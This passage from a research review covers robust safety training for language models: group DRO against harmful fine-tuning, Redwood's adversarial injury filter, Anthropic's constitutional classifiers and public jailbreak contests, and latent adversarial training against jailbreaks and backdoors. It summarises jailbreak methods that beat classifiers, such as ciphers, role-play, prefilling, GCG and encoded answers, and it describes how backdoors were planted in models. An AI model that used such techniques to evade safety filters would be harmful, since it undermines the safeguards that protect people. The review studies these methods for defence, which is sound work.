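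5. The highest losses are not always the dangerous ones. Training on the worst few percent of outputs should help to the extent that those outputs are harmful, and should waste effort to the extent that they are merely difficult or badly scored.

6. Protection weakens when the rare cases change, even within a known category. A model trained on one style of attack should do clearly worse against a new style that asks for the same thing, and methods that generate new variations during training should lose less than methods that reweight a fixed collection.

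## Vulnerability-aware alignment, a direct use of group DRO on safety data

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, applied group DRO to safety training, so their results bear directly on several of these predictions. They wanted a model to keep giving safe answers after later fine-tuning. Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data. If those data include harmful requests with compliant answers, the model starts to comply with other harmful requests too, and even harmless data can weaken its safety training. Researchers call this problem harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues apply their defense only during the provider's safety training, before anyone knows what data a customer will upload.

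### Finding the examples that fine-tuning undoes

The provider starts with a set of safety examples, each a potentially harmful request with a safe answer, and no group labels. Chen and colleagues create the groups by rehearsing the attack. They take a model that has been through ordinary safety training and fine-tune it on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with 10% harmful data mixed in. At $T$ points along the way, they check whether the model's answer to each safety request has become harmful. Let $h_i^t$ be 1 if the answer to request $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 if it is safe, with $h_i^0$ for the answer before the rehearsal. The forgetting count is

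$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\,[\,h_i^t > h_i^0\,].$$

An example with a count above zero is vulnerable, and all others are invulnerable. An example that flipped once is therefore in the same group as one that flipped at every check.

This is only useful if different fine-tuning runs make the model forget the same safety examples. Chen and colleagues compared runs with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). Adding harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples, but the same examples tended to be forgotten at every level. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially between SST-2, AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics), although each run used different harmful examples. The vulnerable examples were a minority of the safety data, and small changes to the model's weights raised its loss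 on them more steeply than on the rest.

### Training against the weaker group

By the end of ordinary safety training, the model has already learned to answer the vulnerable requests safely. It loses those answers later, when fine-tuning moves its weights. Chen and colleagues therefore train on a mixture of two losses for each group $g$, one at the current weights $\theta$ and one at slightly worse weights:

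$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_g(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_g(\theta + \epsilon_g), \qquad \epsilon_g = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_g(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_g(\theta) \rVert}.$$

The perturbation $\epsilon_g$ is a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. It represents the unknown weight changes that a customer's data will cause. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights change.

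On the image benchmarks, group DRO had little left to correct once the model fitted every training example. The perturbation probably also solves this problem. Suppose the loss is 0.02 on both groups, but the perturbation raises it to 1.5 on the vulnerable group and 0.1 on the other. Group DRO would not shift weight toward either group based on the original losses, but it would shift weight toward the vulnerable group based on the perturbed ones.

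An adversarial sampler then decides which group to train on. At each step it picks group $g$ with probability $q_g$, the model trains on examples from that group, and the sampler updates

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\!\left(\eta_q\, \frac{f_g(\theta)}{q_g}\right)$$

before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the group DRO update with sampling in place of loss weights. Dividing by $q_g$ compensates for the fact that the sampler learns nothing about a group it did not pick. If a group has a 20% chance of selection and an $f_g$ of 1, it gets a credit of 5 when selected, which averages out to 1 per step.

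The method uses about 1.5 times as many backward passes (the computations that turn errors into weight changes) as ordinary safety training. The training takes under an hour for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### How much the groups contributed

The main experiments use a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2,000 safety examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers. After safety training, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights on one of four tasks, using 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions), 10% of them harmful. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of answers to 1,000 new harmful requests that a moderation model classifies as harmful. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster are earlier defenses that also act during safety training but treat all examples alike.

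| Safety training | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Vulnerability-aware | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

Average accuracy on the customer's task was 56.8%, against 56.2% with ordinary safety training, so the safety improvement did not come from learning the task less well. Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly. The safety improvement also held at proportions of harmful data not used in the rehearsal. On SST-2, the harmful score fell from 23.1% to 12.4% with no harmful data and from 38.8% to 25.3% with 20% harmful data. The smallest gain, 3.4 points, came on AlpacaEval. Its general instructions look more like the Alpaca rehearsal than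 the other tasks do, so a mismatch between rehearsal and attack is unlikely to explain the weak result.

Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on SST-2:

| Variant | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0% |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9% |
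| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

The full method lowers the harmful score by 12.9 points compared with ordinary training, and the version without groups lowers it by 6.5. About half the gain therefore doesn't depend on groups and most likely comes from perturbing the model's weights. The other half does seem to need groups, though they can be somewhat inaccurate. Swapping a tenth of the examples raised the harmful score by 1.1 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single score (about 1.3 points with 1,000 requests). There is no result for group DRO without the perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show whether worst-group weighting would have had any effect by itself.

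Inverse-frequency sampling, a form of plain upweighting, did much worse than the adaptive sampler. This seems to contradict the image and text benchmarks, where balanced sampling got most of the gain. One possible reason is that a group's size is a poor guide to how much extra weight it needs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), found in synthetic tests that adaptive weights beat weights based on size, especially when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size.

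But size-based sampling also did worse than ignoring the groups, which suggests that it sampled the smaller group too often. Chen and colleagues describe it as setting the sampling probability to the inverse of each group's frequency. Taken literally, this would draw 90% of the samples from a group that makes up 10% of the data. That is close to training on the vulnerable group alone, and the scores for these two approaches are within a point of each other. If this reading is right, nobody has yet compared vulnerability-aware alignment with the stronger baseline of sampling both groups equally often.

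The groups also seem to carry over between models. Chen and colleagues used the groups they had found with Llama to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different developer. After five passes through the SST-2 data, its harmful score was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% for ordinary safety training and 29.5% for the best competing method. The groups may carry over because some requests are harder for any model to keep refusing. But about half of the gain on Llama did not depend on groups, and Chen and colleagues did not run their method on Qwen without groups, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point improvement over ordinary safety training the groups explain.

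### A known attack and a common failure

On a favorable reading, worst-group training transfers to safety data, and the first condition, known groups, is less of an obstacle than it looked. An automatic rehearsal found a weak subset that was fairly stable across tasks, so nobody had to list the kinds of harmful request a model might mishandle. Directing training toward that subset reduced failures on new requests.

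The rehearsal works, however, because the developer knows what kind of attack to expect. Harmful fine-tuning can use any number of datasets, but it is a single process that a provider can run in advance. The simulated attackers mixed in randomly chosen harmful examples, whereas a real attacker could look for the examples that do most damage to this particular defense. The safety examples, the harmful fine-tuning data and the test requests also all come from the BeaverTails family. The test requests were new to the model but of a familiar kind, so the experiment can't show whether protection weakens when the rare cases change.

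The failure isn't rare either. A model with a harmful score of 20% gives a harmful answer to one in five harmful requests, while the workarounds that Anthropic caught in its internal monitoring appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. These rates measure different things, but the gap is so large that the result is weak evidence about rare failures. The same proportional reduction would take a rate of 0.01% to about 0.006%, but it might not happen, because a rehearsal that checks each request a few times would almost never produce such a failure and would classify nearly every example as invulnerable.

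Later work suggests that the earlier defenses are weak baselines. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tested Vaccine and Booster on the newer Qwen-3.5-4B. They did not test vulnerability-aware alignment. With 5% harmful data on SST-2, the harmful score was 42.5% without any special defense, 46.4% with Booster and 57.5% with Vaccine. With 50% harmful data, the scores were 54.6%, 66.5% and 68.8%. The training setup was different, so these results don't refute the earlier comparison, but the gain over ordinary safety training is probably a better measure of what Chen and colleagues achieved.

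### Preventing forgetting without groups

Entesari and Fazlyab's own defense acts while the customer's fine-tuning is running. They want to limit the share of safety examples that get noticeably worse, not the average damage. Let $\Delta_i$ be the increase in loss on safety example $i$ since fine-tuning began. Their target is that at most 5% of examples have a $\Delta_i$ above 0.1. Gradient methods can't work with a count like this, so they impose a stricter condition with a usable slope:

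$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10\,(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0\big) \le 0.05.$$

When the next fine-tuning step would violate the condition, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents the violation. With these settings, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, so the condition requires the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$ to be at most 0.005. The method therefore does limit an average, but one in which improvements on some examples cannot cancel out damage to others.

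The method succeeds at preserving the safety a model had before the customer's fine-tuning. On Qwen-3.5-4B with 50% harmful SST-2 data, the harmful score was 35.0% before fine-tuning and 34.0% afterwards. However, there may have been very little safety to preserve. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 78.6% before and 77.6% afterwards. The provider must also control the fine-tuning, so the method can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

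Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build the protection in beforehand, through reinforcement learning. Group DRO prepares for the worst mixture of known groups. Their objective prepares for the worst model $Q$ that later fine-tuning could produce from the current model $\pi$, within a limited distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\, \text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \pi) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[\,r(y)\,].$$

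$r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the KL divergence measures the distance between the two models. The full objective also has a penalty that keeps $\pi$ close to its starting point. For a suitable constant $\lambda$, the inner problem amounts to maximizing $-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}]$, which gives low-reward answers extra weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used for safety training, an answer with reward 0 gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of one with reward 1.

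Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, these models refused more harmful requests than models trained with the standard version of the algorithm. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the standard and robust models both solved 73.0% of a set of test problems. After fine-tuning on programming, the standard model solved 42.3% and the robust one 64.5%. All the later fine-tuning in the safety experiments used harmless data, so the results are about accidental forgetting rather than deliberate attacks, which need not stay within the distance $\rho$.

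### Groups that a developer can list

Group DRO doesn't need a trial run to identify the groups when they are obvious from the start. Ramesh and colleagues used it to train Gemma-2B, a small language model, to match the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with each country as a group. Compared with the same training without group weights, group DRO raised accuracy for the country with the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and they warn that average accuracy can fall.

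Grouping training data by obvious categories doesn't always work best. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, fine-tuned BERT and related models on sentences about gender, race and religion, then measured how often the models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A score of 50% would mean no bias. BERT scored 59.2% after average-loss training and 59.8% after group DRO with the three topics as groups. It scored 52.3% when a small network formed the groups from the model's internal features and training concentrated on the highest losses within them.

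Most of that improvement may not come from the learned groups, since concentrating on the highest losses within the original three topics already gave 55.7%. The poor result for plain group DRO is also doubtful. The formula, as Gandhi and colleagues write it, weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the overall average loss.

A third option is to let the groups change as the model learns. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them within eight attempts, then gave more weight to the groups with higher losses. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 5 to 7 points, for example from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion-parameter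 model. In a smaller study, accuracy on the worst group of problems was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with their version.

A developer could sort harmful requests the same way, by how often the model gives a harmful answer. This should work for failures that show up regularly in a few samples, but a request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly end up among the solved ones.

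## Redwood Research's injury filter and human-found failures

Random sampling finds a failure only as often as the failure occurs, but a person who is trying to cause one can find it much sooner. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, used such people in an early test of worst-case training for language models. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to write text that would fool a safety filter, trained the filter on that text, and measured how much harder it had become to fool. The models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but the difficulty it had in measuring a rare failure remains.

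### A filter for injuries in stories

In Redwood's task, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, as do illness and death. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposes up to 100 continuations. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores each one for injury, and the system outputs one that scores below a threshold, or nothing if none does. Redwood chose injuries because people can recognize them without special training and small models could do the task acceptably.

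Ziegler and colleagues call their goal high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. Training should prevent catastrophes while keeping average performance good. Here, a catastrophe is an injurious sentence that the classifier lets through. Average performance is how often human raters prefer the filtered text to unfiltered text, with 50% meaning that filtering does not reduce quality. Ziegler and colleagues assume that somebody can recognize a catastrophe in any training example, but that checking every output in deployment would cost too much. Unlike group DRO, their setup does not require a list of the groups in which failures occur.

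Only 2.4% of random continuations contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues raised this to 10% in the initial training data with hand-made rules, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near bread. They then repeated injurious examples up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance. In a preliminary experiment, this repetition seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. Repeating the contractors' adversarial examples three to five times more often had an effect close to zero, and loss functions designed to concentrate on examples near the threshold also had almost no effect. They did not measure the last two attempts rigorously, so this is only weak evidence against weighting.

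### Three rounds of attacks

The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different source of attacks:

1. Contractors wrote a story and a continuation by hand, watching the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit an example once the score was below 5% and they believed that it still contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased the handwritten examples. Redwood kept only the paraphrases that the classifier wrongly accepted as safe or correctly accepted as harmless, 12,514 in all, and had people label them.
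3. Contractors rewrote existing examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and offered replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed as many ordinary examples as they added adversarial ones, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount. They compared the classifiers by labelling 100,033 random continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and by timing contractors as they searched for new failures. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

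| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

### Why only one measure moved

Two misses are too few to compare classifiers. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved it, the expected number of misses would have dropped from two to one, a difference that often arises by chance. Detecting a halving reliably would have taken roughly two million labelled continuations.

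Even a sample that large might have shown no gain, because random text contains few sentences like the ones contractors write by swapping words until the score drops. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 100,000 outputs of the original filtered system contained an injury. Someone reading one output every ten seconds would need roughly 90 hours to find one, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. Search time therefore measures how hard failures are to find deliberately, and it can show an improvement because contractors find many failures in a few days.

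This measure depends on who searches for failures and how. In the final test, contractors wrote attacks by hand or used the rewriting tool, the same two methods that had supplied the training data. Training transferred somewhat between methods, since the tool-assisted attack took longer against each successive classifier, including those not yet trained on any tool-assisted examples. But both methods involved the same task and much the same kind of attacker. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start.

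Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases in which the text only implied an injury. After about an hour with the same tool, a Redwood researcher who searched differently got the filter to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. No one could have inferred from the 2 misses or the 26 minutes that such an obvious failure could still be found.

### What Redwood took back

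The Redwood team later decided its original announcement had been too positive and said it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. Instead, the filter still failed on random text, adversarial training had not reduced that failure rate, and blatant failures remained.

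It also noted that search time may have doubled because the classifier had learned to be wary of telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting, without getting much better at anything else. In a follow-up check with a cut-off of 50% instead of the very strict one, the classifier accepted more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples, although most of them contained an injury. The team attributed this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

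This also suggests why repeating those examples achieved so little. Redwood's classifier apparently still made many training errors but was probably too weak to correct them, whereas the image classifiers had almost no training errors left for reweighting to correct.

The team didn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training fails, because it identified several avoidable mistakes. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which rewarded ambiguous injuries over obvious ones. It had updated the target model only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could use the same trick repeatedly. Many failures also occurred because the model was too weak to notice that a sentence described an injury, so they provide little evidence about a capable model that understands what it is producing.

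### Filters trained on generated attacks

Anthropic has since tested a similar design, a classifier that filters another model's output, on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their filters mainly on generated examples rather than contractors' examples. They started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category, and programs then translated, paraphrased and disguised them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's input. A second reads the model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

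The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in some field. In a two-month contest with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype that guarded information about weapons of mass destruction. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, and Willison (2025) objected on his weblog that a jailbreak that works on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to deploy.

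A revised version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers interfered much more with specialist use, wrongly blocking 26% of a set of very difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

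Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, also reports that the company let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not patch the filters during the week. Still, a 4.4% success rate on a fixed set of attacks did not rule out an attack that worked on every question.

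Further testing uncovered two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless material, such as the functions of a program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question, which defeated a classifier that saw only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. To reduce the computation this required, they added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations.

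An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Attacks per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
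| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk attack took the person who found it 30 hours. Redwood's method divides everyone's time by the number of failures, which would give 1,736 hours per failure here. Both figures are far above Redwood's 26 minutes, though one bad sentence is much easier to get than detailed answers to six questions.

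Small counts are a problem here too. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is somewhat better evidence of progress. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, so the results are not entirely comparable.

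The reductions in compute and refusals are clearer than the gain in robustness. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra compute at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but this is relative to the 0.38% from the sample of 5,000 conversations. The reduction is about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

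### Threshold, weighting or coverage

Much of the reliability in Redwood's experiment came from a strict threshold, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier rejected any continuation that it scored above roughly 0.2%, and it missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries before any adversarial training. The strictness did little harm because the generator could propose another sentence when the filter rejected a harmless one. A chatbot can't replace a user's harmless question with another, so the strictness of Anthropic's prototype led to refusals of harmless questions.

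The later results are harder to explain by strictness. On a sample of prompts from the contest, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training and 0.5% of the time with both prototype classifiers in place. Improved classifiers lowered the success rate further while refusing only 1.74% of traffic, although contest participants had not targeted them specifically. In the two-stage design, the probe's low threshold does little harm because the exchanges it flags, about 5.5% of traffic, only go to the second stage, which refuses far fewer.

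Weighting has a smaller and more specific role. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge it token by token, and even a harmful exchange usually starts innocently. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmless exchange, the weight goes to the worst false alarms, much as in worst-group training. In a harmful exchange it does the opposite and favors the tokens that the probe already gets right, so that the probe isn't penalized for calling an innocent opening innocent. Both the weighting and the averaging lowered the attack success rate, and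 the combination worked best. But these are weights on tokens within an exchange. The experiments don't test whether giving extra weight to rare kinds of attack would help.

The evidence for coverage is stronger. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more attacks, at the same limit on false alarms, when they trained on more data and generally when they used more kinds of disguise. Adding generated examples of harmless requests raised robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of it. Better coverage therefore partly offsets the extra refusals a conservative threshold causes. More data did not always help, however. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the training set brought no improvement.

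A classifier's performance also depends on which parts of a conversation it reads. The exchange classifier used the same training method as the older input classifier, with a threshold set to the same refusal rate on a public collection of conversations, but it read both sides of the exchange. The rate of high-risk attacks fell by about half, although the size of that drop is very uncertain because only two attacks were found. Reweighting the training examples could not have taught an output classifier to decode an answer when the key was in the question, because an output classifier doesn't read the question.

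Coverage also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the prize program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

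## Latent adversarial training against jailbreaks and backdoors

Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't need written attacks like those Redwood's contractors and Anthropic's text generators produced to train classifiers. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. LAT directly changes these activations to make the model fail, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. The training data therefore don't need to contain the prompt that would cause the failure.

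### Attacking activations instead of text

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can search all possible prompts for the few that cause harm. They expect activations to be easier to search, because a network represents text in a more compressed and abstract form as it passes through the layers. For example, many differently worded jailbreaks might all weaken the internal signal that marks a request as harmful. An attack on the activations could weaken that signal directly, without finding any of the wordings.

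Activations are also more practical to attack than prompts. They can change by any amount, so an attacker can calculate which direction of change makes the model behave worse. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so they can't be changed by the tiny amounts this calculation requires.

Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to the point of attack and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. LAT adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the activations for each training prompt $x_i$ with desired answer $y_i$, and solves

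$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The constant $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. Without this limit, the attack could overwrite everything the model had computed about the prompt, and no model could answer properly. Casper and colleagues also keep each perturbed activation within the range that occurs in the current batch.

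For each batch, training alternates between attack and defense:

1. Run the prompts through the first layers and record the activations.
2. Calculate which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest, and move $\delta_i$ a short step in that direction.
3. If $\delta_i$ has become longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Hold $\delta_i$ fixed and adjust the model's weights so that it gives the desired answer anyway.

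Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm that finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. These steps also take most of the computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation in LAT. They cut the total by 29.6% on average for text classifiers, partly by calculating the attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model, though the classifiers became somewhat less robust.

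### Mixed results without a target

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which pushes the model away from the desired answer without aiming for any particular bad one. In each experiment, they planted backdoors in a model and then fine-tuned it on clean data in three ways: with random perturbations of the activations, with adversarial perturbations of the input, and with LAT. For text, they applied the input perturbations to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

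LAT did best on images. Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and compared methods by a score that combines accuracy on normal images with robustness. LAT improved this score 68% more than adversarial training on the input did. The advantage was equally large for removing backdoors triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image. Adversarial training on the input made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

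On Redwood's injury data, LAT improved the combined score only about 1% more than adversarial perturbations of the embeddings did, both against attacks that Redwood's contractors had written and in removing planted backdoors. The model never saw a written attack during this training.

The results for text generation are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in a small model, Llama-2-7B-chat, in two experiments with different training data. Each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsensical answer. LAT removed the backdoors better than training with embedding attacks did on one dataset and worse on the other. With some settings, LAT, training with embedding attacks, and training with random perturbations each made a backdoor stronger, although none of the training data contained a trigger. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable than ordinary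 adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

### Steering toward a harmful answer

An untargeted attack may spend its limited perturbation on making the model incoherent, which isn't the failure a developer fears. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the attack a target. Each of their training examples consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The attack looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

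$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

The defense then swaps the two answers and adjusts the weights to minimize

$$-\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

Without a perturbation, the second term gives training almost nothing to correct in a safety-trained model. If the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the term is only 0.001. If a perturbation raises the probability to 0.9, the term rises to 2.3. Like the weight perturbations in vulnerability-aware alignment, LAT creates new errors for training to correct.

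Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's activations, at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit for each layer. To keep the model useful, they also trained on ordinary conversations without any attack. For Llama-2, they simply mixed these conversations into the training. For Llama-3, they penalized the model for drifting from its original predictions on them, which generally worked better.

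### Six kinds of jailbreak

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the trained models with six kinds of attack. One is a direct, undisguised request. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG are algorithms that search for token strings that make compliance more likely. The many-shot attack combines GCG with a long series of examples of compliance.

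The strongest existing defense in the comparison was R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 18 attack methods on 33 language models. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests, uses GCG to optimize them against the model as it changes, and trains the model to refuse them. It is conventional adversarial training in that every attack is text.

In the table, "embedding attacks" are adversarial perturbations of the embeddings, and Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to these. The attack columns show success rates in percent. The MMLU column shows scores, also in percent, on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The compute column shows the number of passes through the model during training, relative to plain refusal training. Rates for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

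| Model and training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 | – |
| Refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 6,558 |
| Embedding attacks | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 9 |
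| Embedding attacks and targeted LAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 9 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 1 |
| Embedding attacks and untargeted LAT | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 9 |
| Embedding attacks and targeted LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 9 |

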